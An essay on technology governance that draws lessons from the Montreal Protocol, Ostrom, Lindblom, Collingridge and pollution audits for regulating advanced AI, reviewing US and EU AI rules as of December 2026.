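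In the late 1970s, Sweden and the United States were among the first countries to ban CFCs in most spray cans. The preamble to *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* mentions such national and regional measures. American firms that faced limits at home then had a reason to want the same limits for their foreign rivals. In 1986 DuPont, the world's largest CFC producer, publicly supported an international limit. People still disagree about how much the science influenced this decision and how much the prospect of selling substitutes did.

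A country that joined the Montreal Protocol early risked acting alone, so the treaty took effect only once at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled, had ratified it. Members then had to stop buying CFCs from countries outside the treaty, and later had to stop selling to them. The OECD describes these trade restrictions as novel.

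Trade rules like these can make a treaty more attractive to outsiders as more countries join. Suppose the world has 20 similar countries. Staying outside the treaty saves a country $30 million a year, but it loses $3 million a year in trade for every country that has joined. An outsider is $15 million a year better off than it would be inside when there are five members, and $15 million worse off when there are 15. The tipping point is ten members, beyond which the remaining countries gain by joining. If the members also give each newcomer $12 million a year towards new equipment, the tipping point falls to six.

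The real treaty offered this kind of help. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the members set up a fund to cover those countries' costs. *The Montreal protocol must act to prevent global climate change* describes the fund as a response to developing countries' hesitation, and adds that richer members had to share substitutes on favourable terms. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

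Members could also tighten the limits by a vote, without negotiating a new treaty. The original target, halving CFC use by the end of the century, would not have saved the ozone layer. By 1992 the rich countries had agreed to stop nearly all production by 1996. They did not have to work out how each industry would do without CFCs. Electronics firms that had cleaned circuit boards with a CFC found they could wash many of the boards in water, or not wash them at all.

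UNEP, the UN's environment programme, has confirmed that countries have phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances. *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, from the UN's weather agency, WMO, reports that their concentrations over Antarctica peaked around 2000 and have since fallen by about a third relative to their level before the ozone hole. If policies stay in place, WMO expects the ozone layer to recover by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

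The size of the ozone hole in any one year is weaker evidence. WMO (2026) puts the largest ozone deficit of 2025 at 36.7 million tons, against an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010. But NOAA (2026), the American ocean and weather agency, reports that weather caused a greater loss this year, although the long-term recovery is still on track.

Some countries would have acted without the treaty, as Sweden had. A team led by the NASA scientist Paul Newman estimated in 2009 that uncontrolled production would have destroyed two-thirds of the world's ozone by 2065. That calculation assumes production would have kept growing by 3% a year, but governments would probably have become alarmed and restricted it long before then. The treaty still had a very large effect, because the damage lasts for decades after the gases escape.

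The Montreal Protocol's main weakness has been its exemption for chemicals that factories use up in making other chemicals. The drafters assumed that only 0.5% would leak. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* that these emissions are slowing the ozone layer's recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that leaks and space debris together could delay it by up to a decade.

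### How far AI resembles CFCs

A few companies build the most advanced AI, just as a few companies made most of the world's CFCs. Trade restrictions would also be a stronger way to enforce limits on AI than they were under the Montreal Protocol. Very few firms can make the chips that train the largest models, so countries that agreed on limits could refuse to supply chips to countries that did not. This would work only if the countries where those firms operate joined the agreement.

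Most of the other comparisons are discouraging. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to scientific agreement about the danger, available substitutes, and payments that made the deal acceptable to poorer countries. A refrigerator works about as well with a different gas, but a company that agrees not to build a more capable AI has nothing equivalent to sell. CFCs were also a small part of DuPont's business, while AI is the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic.

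The legal scholar Simon Chesterman also compares AI with climate change in *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026). He points out that governments still struggle to act on climate change, even though it moves slowly and scientists largely agree about it. AI moves faster, and there is no such agreement about it.

CFCs were also unusually easy to police because the gases spread through the whole atmosphere, where a handful of stations can detect cheating anywhere. In 2018 a team led by NOAA's Stephen Montzka reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Within a year, a second team traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell sharply. AI training runs can't be detected by sampling the air, so *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) looks to the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties, which combine legal limits with inspections.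 Inspectors can count large data centres more easily than they can judge what a program inside one is doing, and a limit on computing power becomes less useful as developers learn to get the same results with less of it.

### Technologies that people held back

Some possible technologies have not spread, so agreements like the Montreal Protocol can be worthwhile. Nobody is known to have cloned a person, although Scottish researchers produced Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1996, and a team in Shanghai announced two healthy cloned monkeys in 2018 after placing 79 embryos in 21 surrogate mothers. Dozens of countries forbid cloning people, but no global treaty does, because governments could not agree on whether to ban cloning embryos for research as well. The UN settled for a non-binding declaration in 2005.

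Human cloning stayed unused for almost thirty years under a patchwork of laws. But it is a weak test of such laws, because hardly anybody wants it, the failure rate is very high, and a country would gain nothing soon by allowing it. A stronger test would be a technology that gives its users an advantage over their rivals. In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers, before any army had used them widely. These lasers had some military value, but armies had plenty of other weapons.

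Biological weapons are closer to the hard case. The United States gave up its programme in 1969 without waiting for anyone else, and most countries signed a ban in 1972. The Soviet Union signed too, then secretly built the largest programme in history. The treaty had no inspectors who could have detected the programme.

These cases refute the claim that people always use whatever they can invent, but not the narrower claim in "The future of AI is already written", which covers only technologies with a quick and overwhelming advantage. AI that does most people's jobs might well have one. But the cases also suggest that restraint is more likely with an acceptable substitute, a benefit that arrives slowly, and a reliable way to catch cheats. Governments can influence all three to some degree.

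### Many centres of decision

A single worldwide rule works poorly where the right rule depends on local facts. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that managed their own fisheries, pastures and irrigation canals. In the Swiss village of Törbel, a 1517 rule barred villagers from sending more cows to the shared summer pasture than they could feed through the winter. Each farmer's limit depended on the size of their hay store, which neighbours could see, so the villagers did not have to calculate how many cows the mountain could support.

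Ostrom argued for polycentric governance, in which several partly independent decision-making centres have overlapping authority. Each centre knows its own conditions, can copy what works elsewhere, and can fail without making the others fail. A larger body handles what the small ones can't. In American cities, Ostrom's team found that small police forces served their neighbourhoods at least as well as large ones, but that sharing a crime laboratory made sense. In Nepal, farmers who ran their own irrigation systems generally grew more food than those who relied on government-run systems, but the comparison is less conclusive because officials may have built their canals in more difficult places.

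Many of the communities Ostrom studied were small, and their members met often, could watch one another, and had years to learn from mistakes. These advantages disappear when a risk crosses borders quickly, as with an engineered virus, and each additional centre then adds another chance of disaster. Competing centres may also relax their rules to attract business.

This makes polycentric governance suit some parts of AI better than others. A hospital regulator and a school board know different things about how AI fails, and neither has to wait for the other. But a model that can help someone make a virus should have to meet a minimum standard everywhere. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes proposals for hybrid or polycentric arrangements that borrow from several existing bodies, such as the nuclear inspectorate and the UN's climate panel. Chesterman agrees that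 overlapping institutions can experiment and learn from one another, but considers this reading optimistic when respect for international law is so low.

### Small steps and robust plans

When nobody can predict a policy's effects, a government can make a small change, look at the result and adjust. The political scientist Charles Lindblom defended this approach in *The Science of "Muddling Through"* (1959). He observed that officials cannot list every goal and compare every option, so they compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one. People can often agree on the next step even when they disagree about the ultimate goal.

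China tried both sudden and gradual reform in agriculture. In 1958 its leaders forced the countryside into huge communes within months, and tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed. In the late 1970s some villages began letting households farm their own plots, officials saw harvests improve, and by 1984 nearly every village had switched. The economist Justin Yifu Lin estimated in 1992 that the switch explained almost half of the growth in crop output over those years. Much else differed between the two periods, including who was in charge. Still, if household farming had failed in the first few villages, it would have harmed far fewer people than a nationwide failure.

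Critics such as Yehezkel Dror replied in the 1960s that muddling through suits only societies whose present policies are tolerable. Small steps can also fail when a change works only if everyone makes it at once. Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in a single night in 1967, because switching only some vehicles first, such as lorries, would have sent them into oncoming traffic.

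Choices like that, and large investments such as dams, need a different method. Robust decision-making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed, starts with a proposed plan instead of a forecast. Analysts run the plan through thousands of simulated futures, look for conditions shared by the futures in which it fails, change the plan to cope with them, and repeat the process. The goal is a plan that does tolerably in most futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

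Suppose a coastal town has no idea how far the sea will rise. One option is to build a low wall on wide foundations, so the wall can be raised later.

| Total cost, $ million | Sea hardly rises | Moderate rise | Large rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wall | 0 | 60 | 200 |
| Low wall, wide foundations | 25 | 25 | 95 |
| High wall | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The low wall would cost at most $25 million more than whichever option turns out to be cheapest, compared with $80 million for the high wall and $120 million for building nothing. The town can work this out without assigning probabilities to the futures. But if it had good reason to think there was a 90% chance that the sea would hardly rise, and a 5% chance of each of the other two futures, building nothing would cost $13 million on average and the low wall $28.5 million. Paying more for a robust option makes sense only if the town can't trust the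 odds or couldn't survive the worst case.

London's flood plan, Thames Estuary 2100, takes this kind of approach. The planners track indicators such as sea level and bring work forward if those change faster than expected, rather than settling on one forecast for the century. A review in 2023 moved the date for raising some of the defences from 2065 to 2050. Nobody yet knows whether London will be better off than with an ordinary plan, and the same is true of most uses of the method. The method also can't protect anyone from a future that the analysts never thought to simulate.

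### Acting before the effects are known

Waiting for results has its own drawback. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described the problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is new, society can change it easily but doesn't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, factories, habits and jobs depend on the technology, and changing it is expensive.

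Leaded petrol shows how hard it can be to control a technology late. Companies began selling it in 1923, when a few scientists objected but could not prove much. By the time the evidence was strong, engines and refineries had been designed around it, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped only in 2021. CFCs are a partial exception. They were introduced as a safer alternative to refrigerants that were poisonous or caught fire, and nobody had a reason to suspect them for over forty years, yet the world still got rid of them fairly cheaply. Late control is hard when there is no good substitute, but it isn't always hard when one exists.

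Early rules go wrong too. Chesterman cites a 1984 American computer crime law that, read literally, made sharing a password with a spouse punishable by jail.

Whether to act early depends mainly on whether the harm can be undone. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 billion to build in now and $40 billion to add later, and there is a one-in-five chance that it will prove necessary. Waiting costs $8 billion on average, which is slightly better than building it now. But if the technology, when dangerous, also does $300 billion of permanent damage before anybody notices, waiting costs a fifth of $340 billion, or $68 billion. Lindblom's method relies on learning from mistakes, so it works well for the first kind of problem and badly for the second, where the mistake is discovered too late to undo the damage.

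Collingridge advised favoring technologies whose mistakes are easy to correct, and keeping them that way. A bill in the US Congress would apply this advice to AI. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, describes a requirement that developers of the most powerful systems keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall one it has published for anyone to copy. Collingridge's dilemma also applies here, because the switch becomes harder to use as hospitals and banks come to rely on the system.

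Another approach is to decide in advance what evidence will trigger a stricter rule, as London's planners did. Anthropic's promise to pause was one such trigger, but the company had set it and could also remove it. A trigger fixed by law is harder to remove, but companies can game it more easily. Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, warns that firms split up their systems or move functions to other countries to stay under a regulatory threshold. Paz's evidence comes from engineering students who arranged their courses around university rules, so it applies to AI companies only by analogy, though the analogy is believable.

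### Finding out what is happening

Small steps, triggers and treaties all depend on someone noticing the results. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misread an ambiguous instruction and descended too early, narrowly missing a mountain. The airline warned its own pilots, but six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The United States soon set up a confidential system for reporting near misses, open to every airline's staff and run by NASA, which has no power to punish them. Flying has become far safer since then, but better engines, radar and training also contributed, so it is uncertain how much the reporting system helped.

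A similar gap exists between AI companies, since one developer may learn of a dangerous failure months before its rivals repeat it. California's frontier AI law, Senate Bill 53, requires large developers to report serious safety incidents to the state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state.

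Companies may not report what would embarrass them, so governments also want outsiders to check. The best evidence on how to do this comes from an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013 by the economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues. Normally, each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particle pollution, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a common pool and rechecked some of their readings. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to pass a factory that had broken the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

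Who pays the auditor therefore matters a great deal. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that six companies that had signed a White House accord (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) agreed in early December 2026 to hire external auditors by the end of the month. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for finishing the audits. If each company also picks and pays its auditor, the arrangement will resemble the one that failed in Gujarat. AI auditors also have a harder job, because nobody can measure how dangerous a model is the way a meter measures particles. News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, although lawmakers are still learning what evaluators do.

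Government evaluators can have conflicts of interest too. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), staff at the Commerce Department's AI centre have been reporting informally to a White House office, which has raised doubts about their independence. An administration that wants American companies to stay ahead may not welcome a finding that a model is too dangerous to release.

Measurement also needs steady funding, which is hard to defend once a problem seems to be going away. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the world is losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery. A smaller network might have taken years longer to trace the illegal CFC emissions to eastern China.

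### AI rules in December 2026

Members of Congress have proposed three serious bills on the most advanced AI, but none has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating models, and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Bill | Who tests the models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
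| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing a model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Limits on how fast capabilities grow, and liability for unintended harm to others |

The evaluators are meant to address hidden information, since a company's staff know which tests went badly and an official who reads only the published summary does not. Senator Adam Schiff, who introduced the MONITOR Act, also supports monitors inside companies. He argues in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that the law must require every company to have them. That would stop careful companies from losing ground to careless ones. However, monitors who spend years inside a company may come to share its outlook,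 so it would be sensible to rotate them or have others recheck their work.

Liability works more like Stockholm's congestion charge. A company that must pay for the damage it causes has a reason to use what its own engineers know, so the regulator doesn't have to know how to prevent every accident. This fails for the largest harms, since no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

The power to limit how fast capabilities grow is new in American legislation. It would let the regulator slow development until measurement caught up, and in effect ban fully automated AI research. It would also give officials more choices than allowing or blocking a model, which matters under Ashby's law of requisite variety. If the danger turned out to be small, using this power would do serious harm by delaying useful medicines and other inventions.

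The SAFE AI Act would let the government halt dangerous models almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider that delay the Act's biggest problem. Some delay is hard to avoid, because a new regulator has to hire people who understand the models, often from the companies it will regulate.

The European Union has rules for AI but has postponed some of them. Its AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect that July postponed them until December 2027, and until August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Companies would have struggled to meet the original dates because the technical standards they needed were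 late. The postponement gives regulators time to write better rules, but in the meantime employers continue to buy software that will be awkward to replace.

None of the three American bills would override stronger state laws. The original version of the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, was meant to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By November, the sponsors of the SAFE AI Act called their proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs. A federal minimum that states can exceed follows Ostrom fairly closely, because it sets a common standard for dangers that spread and lets states try something stricter.

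State experiments can stall as easily as federal ones. In July the state senate in Massachusetts voted for a measure under which developers of the most advanced AI models would need outside evaluators to check them for catastrophic risks. The measure is part of an economic development bill. The House version doesn't include it, and the bill will lapse if the two chambers don't agree by 5 January (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*).

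No one can coordinate these rules worldwide. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only seven countries had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, while more than half of all countries had joined none. Governments control markets and infrastructure, but a few companies decide what to build, how quickly, and when to release it. Chesterman argues that talk of what "we" should do about AI hides this division of power. A single global decision-maker (a "singleton") could act for everybody, but none exists today, and American rules alone would leave developers in China free to continue.

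### What one company, official or researcher can do

A company that can't change an industry by leaving it may still help establish rules that bind the whole industry, as DuPont did when it supported limits on CFCs. Its support mattered partly because it had opposed such limits for years. Some AI companies are moving in this direction. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed a shared body to test advanced models before release.

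Companies also try to shape the rules to suit themselves. In October Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. A company that wants others to believe in its good intentions can support a rule that would put it at a disadvantage, and publish its own failures before a law requires it.

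Officials can often achieve the most by preparing reforms in advance. Chesterman observes that major changes in international institutions usually follow a crisis, as the United Nations followed the Second World War. A crisis leaves little time for drafting, so whoever already has a workable text has unusual influence over the result. Officials can also set details that attract little attention, such as who pays the auditors, which the Gujarat experiment suggests can determine whether an inspection system works.

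Researchers can measure things that nobody else is measuring. Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey announced the ozone hole in May 1985, using records their station had kept since the 1950s with a fairly simple instrument. An American satellite had recorded the same losses, but its software had marked the readings as probable errors. NASA scientists confirmed the hole soon afterwards and would probably have found it without the British team, perhaps a year or two later. By then, governments might have finished negotiating the Montreal Protocol, which they signed 28 months after Farman's paper appeared.
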